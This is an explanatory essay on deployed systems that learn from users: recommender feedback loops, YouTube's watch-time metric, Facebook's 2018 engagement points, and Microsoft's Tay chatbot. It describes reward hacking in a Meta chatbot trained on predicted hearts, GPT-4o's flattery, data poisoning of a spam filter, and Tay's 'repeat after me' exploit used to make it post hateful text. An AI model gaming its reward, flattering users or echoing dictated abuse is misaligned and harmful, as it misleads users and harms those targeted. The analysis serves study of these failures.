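# Tay, engagement-ranked feeds and the GPT-4o rollback: deployed systems that went wrong by learning from their users

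## How a deployed system learns from its users

Developers of machine learning systems usually train a model on collected data and release it, after which it does not change. Some systems, however, keep learning from their users after release. Search engines and social media feeds have done this for more than a decade, and chatbot makers adopted the practice later. Developers do it partly to save money. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that user ratings are free, while paid annotators are expensive. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes learning from deployment as a general way to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots.

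Three episodes are often cited as examples of what can go wrong when a deployed system learns from its users. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. From about 2012, large platforms trained their recommender systems (the software that picks and orders what each person sees) on engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time, comments, shares and return visits. Critics came to blame these systems for spreading sensational and divisive material. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, because the update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The three cases involved quite different mechanisms, which a single story about users teaching a machine bad habits would obscure. Explaining those mechanisms requires some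 vocabulary.

### The training cycle

After a company releases a model, it logs what users type, what they click, how long they watch and which buttons they press. Software then turns the log into training examples, mostly by pairing each action with what the person was looking at. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which a program matches a stream of user actions with a stream of recorded facts about users and items. The program has to store unmatched records because someone may buy a product days after first seeing it. Training on the matched examples changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The company then releases the changed model, and the process repeats.

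In symbols:

θ(t+1) = Train(θ(t), D(θ(t)))

Here θ(t) stands for the parameters of the version in use at round t, D(θ(t)) for the data people generate while using it, and Train for whatever procedure produces the next version. The notation adapts that of *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies the case where retraining picks the parameters with the smallest average error on D(θ(t)).

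The θ(t) inside the D means that a deployed system's data depend on the model it is running. A program that learns to recognise cats from a fixed collection of photographs gets the same photographs however well it performs, so its data are simply D. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The rate makes default more likely, and the bank's records then seem to confirm the prediction. Recommenders have a simpler version of the problem. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) notes that a user may have no way to show interest in an item that the system never displayed.

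Retraining alone does not create this dependence. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) makes explicit that there is no loop through the model if the new data would have been the same whatever the model did. A weather model that retrains every night on thermometer readings has no such loop, because its forecasts don't change the temperature.

### Four ways in

A user feedback signal is anything users do that a system records and learns from. It can enter the cycle at different points.

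Most directly, a deployed system learns by imitating its users' messages. The messages become training examples, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) places itself in a line of work that includes a chatbot by Hancock and colleagues, which extracted new training examples from its own conversations. A system of this kind learns from insults as readily as from jokes, unless something filters the insults out first.

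A recommender uses behaviour as a target to predict. It estimates how likely a person is to click on an item, like it or comment on it, and then sorts the items by those estimates. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, describe the usual core as a weighted sum. In its simplest form:

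score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(comment)

Real formulas often have hundreds more terms. People at the company choose the weights, and if they set w₃ at five times w₂, a predicted comment counts five times as much as an equally probable like. The feed can be poor even when the predictions are excellent, because P(click) doesn't measure whether the click is worth anything to the user.

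Users' behaviour can also serve as a reward signal, the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this training works for a chatbot. The model writes responses to a prompt, and training makes those with higher reward scores more likely and those with lower scores less likely. Developers normally weight and combine several signals. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and the predicted heart 0.1 or 0.3. A chatbot trained this way can produce replies that nobody has written before, whereas a ranker only reorders what other people have made.

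Finally, user behaviour can decide whether a company releases a new version. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically run launch experiments for one to two weeks. In the Meta study, each version answered at least a million prompts. The baseline version received about 1,000 hearts per million replies, and the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received about 1,280, or 28% more. An A/B test selects among finished models without changing their parameters, but a company that runs one launch after another and keeps the winners is still optimising for the test's measure.

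A system can use the same signal in several of these ways. Han and colleagues predicted hearts and then used them as a reward. They also recommend using the prediction to help decide whether to release a model, because across ten model versions it correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that A/B tests later found. They rightly want separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety as well. If training has raised the same number that the release test measures, a good test result is expected whether or not raising that number was wise.

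### Ratings, clicks and the pace of updates

Some signals are explicit, meaning that the user intends to give a judgment, as with a star rating, a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Others are implicit, and the system infers a judgment from a click or from viewing time. The distinction isn't always clear. Han and colleagues call the heart an implicit signal, though deliberately pressing a heart seems closer to giving a rating than to clicking.

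Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) points out that there is no data on non-clicks. A log shows which result a person opened, but not whether they judged the others useless or never looked at them. Explicit signals are easier to interpret but scarce, and they come only from users who bother to give them. Platforms can get around this self-selection by surveying a random sample of users. Cunningham and colleagues list possible questions, including whether an item was worth the user's time, and five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used surveys about single items.

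Such surveys matter because people's behaviour can conflict with their opinions. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Someone may watch car-crash videos for an hour every night but say in a survey that they would like to see fewer. Neither is automatically the true preference (people give flattering accounts of themselves in surveys), but a system that records only viewing time cannot detect the conflict.

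Systems also differ in how fast they learn. In online learning, the model updates continuously as data arrive. ByteDance's system reads new examples straight from the stream and, at intervals of minutes, sends some of the updated parameters to the machines that serve users, on the reasoning that a person's interests can change that quickly. In batch retraining, the developer collects data, trains a new version and then releases it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT this way, with five major updates in about a year. Kongsilp used an arrangement in between, in which small models worked through tasks by day and retrained every night.

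Online learning leaves very little time between a bad signal and the bad behaviour it causes, so any defence has to be automatic. Batch retraining produces a candidate model that people can examine before release, though they may not check for the right problem.

### Feedback loops, poisoning and proxy drift

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape how users behave, and its next version is trained on that behaviour. For example, a navigation app recommends a clear road, and so many drivers take it that it jams. The app learns from the jam and sends the next drivers elsewhere. The jam forms even though nobody attacked the app and travel time is a sensible thing to measure.

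That example, from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is a loop that works against its own predictions. Others reinforce theirs, and Hardt has a simple model of one. Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Let s be the minutes that depend on the video alone, and β the extra minutes that each predicted minute brings about through better placement. If retraining sets the next prediction equal to the average that the platform observes, then

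f(t+1) = s + β · f(t)

If s = 10, β = 0.5 and the first prediction is zero, the next predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they approach s/(1 − β) = 20, which is twice s. If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit, though Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions during training makes them settle again.

A feedback loop does not have to grow without limit or do harm. When β is the same for every video, all the figures grow by the same factor and the videos stay in the right order. The order can change when β varies between videos. For example, a video with s = 10 and β = 0.2 settles at 12.5 minutes, while one with s = 8 and β = 0.5 settles at 16 minutes and ranks above it. These figures come from a model, and β would have to be measured on any real platform.

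Poisoning is deliberately supplying data or ratings so that a system learns something its operator does not want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, likewise requires an adversary who interferes with training. One of its examples is an attack on a spam filter. The attacker sends junk mail stuffed with words from legitimate messages, and the filter trains on this mail and starts to block legitimate messages. If a user gets a chatbot to say something vile in one conversation without affecting its parameters, Vassilev and colleagues class that as a direct prompting attack rather than poisoning.

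Well-meaning users can teach a system bad lessons, and this is not poisoning either. Williams and colleagues list malicious feedback separately from honest feedback, which can also mislead a model because users like to hear their views confirmed, rate before the consequences arrive, and often cannot see what the system did. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers could not tell whether the model had completed their task, and 80% of the examples it learned from were failures for which a customer had thanked it. The customers were programs and the models very small, so the percentage may not carry over to people, but the same mechanism requires only that users politely thank a system without knowing whether it succeeded.

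A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal its designers care about. Proxy drift is the widening gap between the two as the optimisation goes on. For example, a student might prepare for an exam with a folder of old marked essays, in which the long ones tended to get better marks. Even if the markers were honest and the folder never changes, the student may write longer and longer essays, well past the point where length helps.

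In the training data for Han and colleagues' Meta study, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of the model's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline, which gave hearts no weight in training, to 2.0% when predicted hearts had a weight of 0.1 and 2.8% at a weight of 0.3. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, the more common term when the proxy is a reward signal. The two versions that gave weight to hearts each came from one round of training on reactions Meta had already collected, so there was no feedback loop.

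The mechanisms can be told apart by what would stop them. A feedback loop ends when the developer stops training on data that the deployed model has influenced. Poisoning ends when hostile contributions no longer get into the training data. Proxy drift can persist after both changes, in which case the developer has to optimise less hard or find a better measure. The mechanisms can also occur together. A chatbot that drifts towards flattery might keep the users who enjoy it and lose the rest, and training the next version on the remaining users' ratings would add a feedback loop to the drift. A single bad update would not be enough to show such a loop, because the evidence has to come from more than one round of training.

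To diagnose a real failure, an investigator needs to know what the signal was, how it entered the system, and who supplied it, since the same words may come from a coordinated group or from millions of ordinary users. The investigator also needs to know how quickly the system was updated, because it cannot have learned a behaviour from its users before any update took place. The last things to establish are what could have shown the fault, before release or soon after, and whether anyone was measuring it.

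## Recommenders trained on clicks, watch time and reactions, 2012 to 2021

A large platform holds too many items to score each one for every visitor, so its recommender works in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes YouTube's system. One model picks a few hundred candidates out of millions of videos, mainly from the person's watch and search history. A second model scores each candidate using more detailed information, such as how many videos the person has watched from the same channel. YouTube shows the videos with the highest scores, logs what the viewer does next and trains later versions of both models on the logs.

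Many platforms predict several kinds of engagement at the scoring stage and combine them in the weighted sum that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Retraining changes the estimated probabilities but usually not the weights, because people set those. A model can therefore get better every year at predicting comments without anyone reconsidering how much a comment should count.

A feed built this way can go wrong if earlier rankings have distorted the log used for its estimates, or if the company has based its weights on a poor proxy. YouTube chose a poor proxy early on.

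### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube designed its recommendations to produce views. Meyerson (2012), in the company's blog post *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, conceded that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. Uploaders choose their own titles and thumbnails, so they can easily promise something the video doesn't contain. YouTube responded by favouring watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching.

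Covington and colleagues explain how their scoring model does this. It trains on past showings of videos, some of which led to a click. A showing without a click counts once in training, while a showing with a click counts in proportion to the minutes watched. For a group of similar showings, the model then learns to estimate roughly

(total minutes watched) / (number of showings without a click)

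Since most showings don't lead to a click, this is close to the average number of minutes watched per showing. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 100 times. Ten people click on the first, which has a misleading thumbnail, and leave after half a minute. Five people click on the second and stay for four minutes each. The first video gets more clicks, but on the new measure it scores 5/90, or about 0.06, while the second scores 20/95, or about 0.21.

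Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views dropped by 20% as soon as the company started using watch time in its recommendations. Views could have dropped because many of the earlier ones were clicks that people regretted, or because the system had started to recommend longer videos, which left people time for fewer of them. The figure alone isn't enough to tell which, and both the figure and the explanation come from YouTube.

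Ranking by watch time can favor longer videos. A three-minute video that 10% of people click on and watch to the end averages 0.3 minutes of watch time per showing. A half-hour video that only 5% click on and abandon after twelve minutes averages 0.6. Uploaders who understand this have a reason to make their videos longer. A log of minutes also doesn't show whether a viewer was fascinated or had left the room. By 2021, according to Goodrow, YouTube had begun asking some viewers to rate videos out of five stars. It counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time", and trained a model to predict the answers of viewers it hadn't surveyed.

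Uploaders who used clickbait were exploiting the difference between what YouTube measured and what it wanted, so changing the measure was a sensible response. Clickbait is not poisoning in the strict sense, because the clicks came from real people and accurately reflected their curiosity. Fake accounts that click on command are a separate problem, with separate defences.

### How luck can look like preference

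Distorted estimates are harder to notice, because they can arise when everyone is honest and the measure is reasonable. For example, two videos, A and B, might each get a click from 10% of the people who see them, in a system that always shows the video with more total clicks. Both start at zero, and once A happens to get the first click, the system shows only A. After another 1,000 showings, A has gained about 100 clicks and B still has none. Anyone reading the log would conclude that people strongly prefer A, and a model trained on the log would predict the same.

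Ranking videos by clicks divided by showings can still exclude a better video. Suppose A's measured rate is about 10%, and B has had one showing and no click, so its measured rate is 0%. A system that always picks the higher rate will never show B again. But if B's true rate were 20%, its first showing would get no click four times out of five.

Exploration does help. The system deliberately shows some items that its current estimates don't favour. If B gets 5% of the next 1,000 showings, it is shown 50 times and gets about five clicks. That is enough to show that people do click on B, but far too little to tell a 10% click rate from a 12% one. As a related precaution, YouTube's engineers trained their candidate model on everything people watched, including videos embedded on other websites, because a model that learned only from its own recommendations would rarely have picked up new material.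 People also find real videos through links, searches and subscriptions, so a lock as complete as the one in the example is unlikely.

Several groups have modeled what such loops do when there are many users and items. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated users who only partly knew how much they would enjoy an item and were more likely to choose items near the top of a list. They retrained the recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Although users' tastes never changed, their choices became more alike than they would have been under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes, and users didn't enjoy their choices more as a result. Some users also lost more than others.

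*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user sees the item and ignores it. More interest makes the next click more likely, which raises interest again. Under fairly broad conditions, interests in repeatedly shown items drift towards extremes, and the design of the recommender mostly affects how fast. A recommender that predicts clicks perfectly produces extremes sooner than one that picks at random. Random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items both slow the drift. These results depend heavily on the assumption about how interest changes. People get bored, and a model in which the twentieth cooking video makes a person keener on the twenty-first will produce extremes that may never occur in real life.

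### Giving more weight to likes and shares

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) focuses on how a ranking weights different kinds of engagement, which those two models barely cover. In its model, a platform ranks news items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a "highlight" (a like or a share) adds a further η. People arrive one at a time, see the ranking produced by earlier visitors, choose an item and perhaps highlight it. The platform updates the ranking before the next person arrives.

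The results depend on what Germano and colleagues assume about these people. Each person has an opinion on some factual question, and these opinions form a bell curve around the truth. Most people prefer to click on items from their own side. An item is more likely to be clicked than an otherwise similar item one place below it, by a constant factor between 1 and 2. People highlight only items that are close to their own opinion, and those with extreme opinions are more likely to highlight anything.

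Call the position of an item y, the share of items published at that position f(y), and the number of highlights to be expected there, relative to clicks, μ(y). In the long run, the share of clicks going to position y is approximately proportional to

(1 + η · μ(y)) · f(y)

When η is zero, people's clicks follow what publishers produce, and as η grows, they increasingly follow what people highlight. Suppose moderate and extreme items are equally common, with μ = 0.01 for the moderate ones and 0.05 for the extreme ones. At η = 0 they get equal shares of clicks. At η = 100 the factors are 2 and 6, so the extreme items get three times as many clicks as the moderate ones, although nobody's opinion has changed.

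When Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in their simulations, the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on rose from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides clicked on rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that profits from engagement would choose a high η. They suggest a tax on each highlight to make a lower η more attractive to platforms.

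A fair objection is that the conclusion is largely contained in the assumption that people with extreme views highlight more, though the assumption has some support. Germano and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million American Facebook users in which shares of political and other serious news clustered at the two ideological ends, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. If that is right, the same weight could be harmless for recipes and damaging for politics. The model also keeps the supply of items fixed, so its publishers never learn what the ranking rewards, whereas publishers on Facebook said they had learned this.

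### Facebook's points system of 2018

Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had been adjusting its ranking weights for years. In early 2017 it began to count emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" for more than likes. Digital Trends reported at the time that Facebook considered a reaction a stronger sign that someone wants to see similar posts. In January 2018 the company made a much larger change, reorganising its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

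Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, gave to journalists, regulators and Congress in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) told the story first, in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Metz, at CNN, added details of the formula from the same documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have since published many of the documents in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, including a series of notes on the metric.

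Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a benefit to users. He said research had found that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends and family. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. The company also had an internal motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. According to Hagey and Horwitz, staff feared that users might eventually leave, and a data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the decline never really worked out its cause.

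The company needed weights for its new metric quickly, and Metz found that staff put together the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what would get people to post more. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note describing this work doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

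For the first half of 2018 the points were as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, including "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Both news reports give the same figures except for the RSVP, which is worth 15 points in Metz's account and 30 in Hagey and Horwitz's. To be significant, a comment needed at least five different words or symbols. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor based on how close the people were, which was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

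This scoring favoured posts that provoked arguments. A family photo with 60 likes and four significant comments, all from friends whose interactions count in full, would score 60 + 4 × 30 = 180 points. A provocative political post with 10 likes, 10 angry faces and 20 significant comments from people arguing with each other would score 10 + 50 + 600 = 660. Even if everyone in the argument were a stranger and Facebook multiplied the total by 0.3, the post would score 198 and still beat the photo. Nearly all its points come from comments, and a furious comment counts as much as a kind one.

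Facebook included these points in the metric it used to judge its feed. Engineers then arranged the feed to raise that metric, so the weights in the ranking software may not have matched the points exactly.

The change seems to have increased engagement for a while. According to an internal note from November 2019, cited by Metz, MSI had increased daily use, revenue and interactions between users during 2018. The note also records more time spent on the News Feed, whereas Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform declined, as the company had predicted. Both could be right, since the feed is only part of the platform and the figures may come from different tests.

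Despite gains elsewhere, by April 2018 ranking by meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By that September, Facebook had chosen 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

Users' own reports were also mixed. They found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, so that part of the change did roughly what Zuckerberg had promised. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

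### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was going viral while its self-care articles and animal stories struggled. One list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. His staff, he wrote, felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a stake in the matter, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for much of its audience and its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months.

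Facebook's researchers tested part of the complaint. In November 2018 one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and upsetting news would attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. Still, a publisher who tracked these numbers would have seen that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher predicted that some publishers would do what was profitable even if it harmed their audience.

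The most direct evidence of adaptation comes from political parties. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European parties had told the company about the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the ranking. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. Some parties said they had moved their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

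These estimates come from people with an obvious interest in blaming someone else for their own attacks, and the Polish figure comes from one team. Politics was also getting rougher for other reasons. Hagey and Horwitz mention that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence, which would have produced many insults even without Facebook's influence. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, and the points system would be expected to create it.

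The reports describe a feedback loop that runs through the people who write posts. Facebook rewards posts that get comments and reshares, publishers notice and write more provocative posts, and the ranking system then has more of those to choose from. This can happen even if viewers don't change. If Facebook retrained its prediction models on the new mixture of posts, as is normal for recommenders, the loop would also have run through the training data. But the news reports don't compare successive versions of those models, so the documents they quote are much better evidence about the ranking weights and the publishers than about any effect of retraining. Even without retraining, the same ranking weights could have led the Polish party to learn the same lesson.

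### Changing the weights

Some of the trouble was foreseeable. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage?* quotes a Facebook employee who asked colleagues whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversy. For example, the employee said, a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a story about one political figure punching another would get plenty of angry faces. Colleagues replied that it was possible and that the company was trying to avoid promoting that kind of bait.

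Facebook took almost three years to reduce the angry reaction's weight in feed ranking to zero. In November 2019 an internal study found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine material than on other political and health content. By December all emoji reactions still counted the same, each worth four times as much as a like. The following month the company decided to reduce the weight of all reactions equally, because staff were reluctant to judge particular emotions. The angry reaction later fell to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 Facebook announced internally that it would count for zero, "haha" and "wow" for 1 point, and "love" for 2.

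The choice of a weight can be informal. According to Metz, the people who proposed that last step had talked to the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Facebook also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. But if longer comments kept anything like their original 30 points, a long angry comment still added far more to a post's total than an angry-face reaction.

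Other staff focused on reshares. Data scientists had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and in April 2019 one of them proposed limiting "deep" reshares, which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Later the team turned to a component called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score for one person if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

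Early tests suggested that reducing the downstream component for political and health content reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. It made broader versions of the change in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. According to an undated internal plan, some staff wanted to remove the component for all content because the narrower change depended on software that recognised political posts, and this software missed a lot of them in many of the countries that the company considered most at risk.

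Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed a wider change to Zuckerberg and recorded his answer in an April 2020 memo. She wrote that he was open to testing it, but that the company wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". If MSI wrongly counts angry arguments as meaningful, a fix that reduces those arguments should also reduce MSI. Facebook was using the suspect measure to decide whether to correct it, much as a chatbot developer might judge a model trained to collect hearts by how many hearts it collects. A drop in MSI could have reflected a real loss to users, such as fewer conversations between friends, but Facebook couldn't tell from the total which kind of conversation had declined.

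In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering responsible for ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook disputed the Journal's reporting. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the feed had always taken account of likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested the new scale three times on some of its users before launch and revised it continually since. The published points are consistent with much of this. Facebook didn't invent engagement ranking in 2018, and it did eventually correct some of the weights. Backstrom argued that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation,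 and that the company employed a team to catch them. His general claim about proxies is hard to dispute, but Zuckerberg had turned down that team's wider proposal.

Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, replied to the whole series of articles in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research and accused the Journal of quoting selectively. He wrote that not every idea a researcher raises is worth adopting and that some fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. That is a reasonable caution about leaked memos, which tend to record one team's side. But Clegg did not discuss the 2018 change or the reports from political parties. Six months earlier, in *You and the Algorithm* (2021), Facebook had objected more broadly to the idea that algorithms rob people of their free will. Publishers and parties did make their own choices,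 but they made them in response to a scoring system. One can hold them responsible for their posts and still think that Facebook picked the wrong weights.

Andy Stone, another spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He was answering a broader claim than the internal researchers had made. They had written that the change made public content angrier, which could be true even if no reader's politics changed.

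Germano and colleagues looked for an effect on readers using surveys from Italy and the United States. They compared people who relied on the internet, and particularly Facebook, for political information with people who didn't, before and after the change. Relative to the second group, the first became more likely to report extreme positions and more hostile towards the other side. The effect on extreme positions may have taken time to appear. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without MSI. This is uncertain because both countries held national elections in 2018, and people who follow politics online may have reacted differently to the campaigns. Randomised experiments on feeds avoid that problem, but they usually change the ranking for too few users to affect what publishers write.

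## Tay on Twitter, March 2016

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was online for about 16 hours, whereas Facebook adjusted its 2018 feed-ranking weights over several years. People sent Tay messages, and it sometimes repeated their words. Nothing Microsoft published suggests that Tay learned from likes, retweets or any other rating of its answers, so if it learned from its users at all, it learned from what they wrote.

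The usual account of Tay's failure is that it learned from the language of the tweets people sent it, and that trolls (people who provoke others online for fun) exploited this to make it say vile things. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, gave this account four days after the launch. Microsoft has never published a technical explanation that would confirm or refute it, but the surviving evidence suggests that much of the worst output had a simpler cause.

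### What Microsoft expected

Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate the speech of Americans aged 18 to 24, partly as research into how people converse and partly as entertainment. Tay was related to XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that had 20 million registered users in 2016, mostly on Chinese social media. According to Microsoft's website, as reported by Hobson, the developers built Tay mainly from anonymised and filtered public data, along with material written by staff, including improvisational comedians.

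The website also promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". XiaoIce gave Microsoft some reason to expect this. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, quote the head of XiaoIce's development team, who wrote that XiaoIce had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop" and could only get better. More conversations give a chatbot more examples of how people answer each other, which helps as long as most of those people are trying to have a conversation.

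But "smarter" could mean several things. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people, a much narrower kind of learning than changing how it spoke to everyone.

Microsoft said it had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested it under various conditions. Tay gave canned answers on some subjects, including Gamergate (an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry) and the death of Eric Garner, a Black man killed by New York police in 2014. But Spokane Public Radio (2016) noted that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Microsoft seems to have covered a few current controversies but missed some much older and more obvious subjects.

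### Sixteen hours online, and a brief return

Tay posted its first tweet, "hellooooooo world!!!", on the morning of 23 March 2016. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed part of the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), giving clock times but no time zone. At 11:00 someone started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. For almost six hours they trolled Tay more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy a message that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/, with a demonstration.

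Over the day Tay praised Hitler, endorsed conspiracy theories about the 11 September 2001 attacks and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom Gamergate had already targeted. Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets and then took Tay offline. Its sign-off, which Snopes (2016) reproduces with the date 24 March, was "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx".

By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy report about 93,000 for the account at the end of April. Deletions probably explain the difference, and they also removed some of the evidence an outsider would need.

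Microsoft's first statements to the press gave two different explanations for Tay's behavior. In one, Microsoft wrote that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate. In another, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which suggests that users exploited a skill Tay already had rather than teaching it a new one.

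On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that some people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't say what the vulnerability was. He wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

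Tay returned on 30 March. Microsoft said it had put Tay back online inadvertently during testing, Fortune reported. Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, which reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The repeated message looks like a stock reply to people who write too quickly. Since the tweets mentioned Tay's own username, Tay was probably replying to itself. If so, this was an ordinary programming loop that involved no learning, and it suggests that at least some of Tay's replies came from fixed rules.

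### Dictation

The "repeat after me" command didn't require Tay to learn anything. The user gave the command, Tay agreed, the user sent a sentence and Tay posted it. The exchange didn't have to change the system or its replies to anyone else. But the user could take a screenshot of only Tay's post, and anyone who saw it would think Tay had come up with the sentence.

In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer claims to have analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that users had dictated almost all of the objectionable ones. He published only a small sample, which he says was not random, so his proportion is hard to check. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets, in a report that the AI Incident Database preserves, and concluded that many of the nastiest came from copying users but that some of the weirder ones were unprompted. Neff and Nagy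 also record that a user asked Tay to repeat a white supremacist slogan, and it did.

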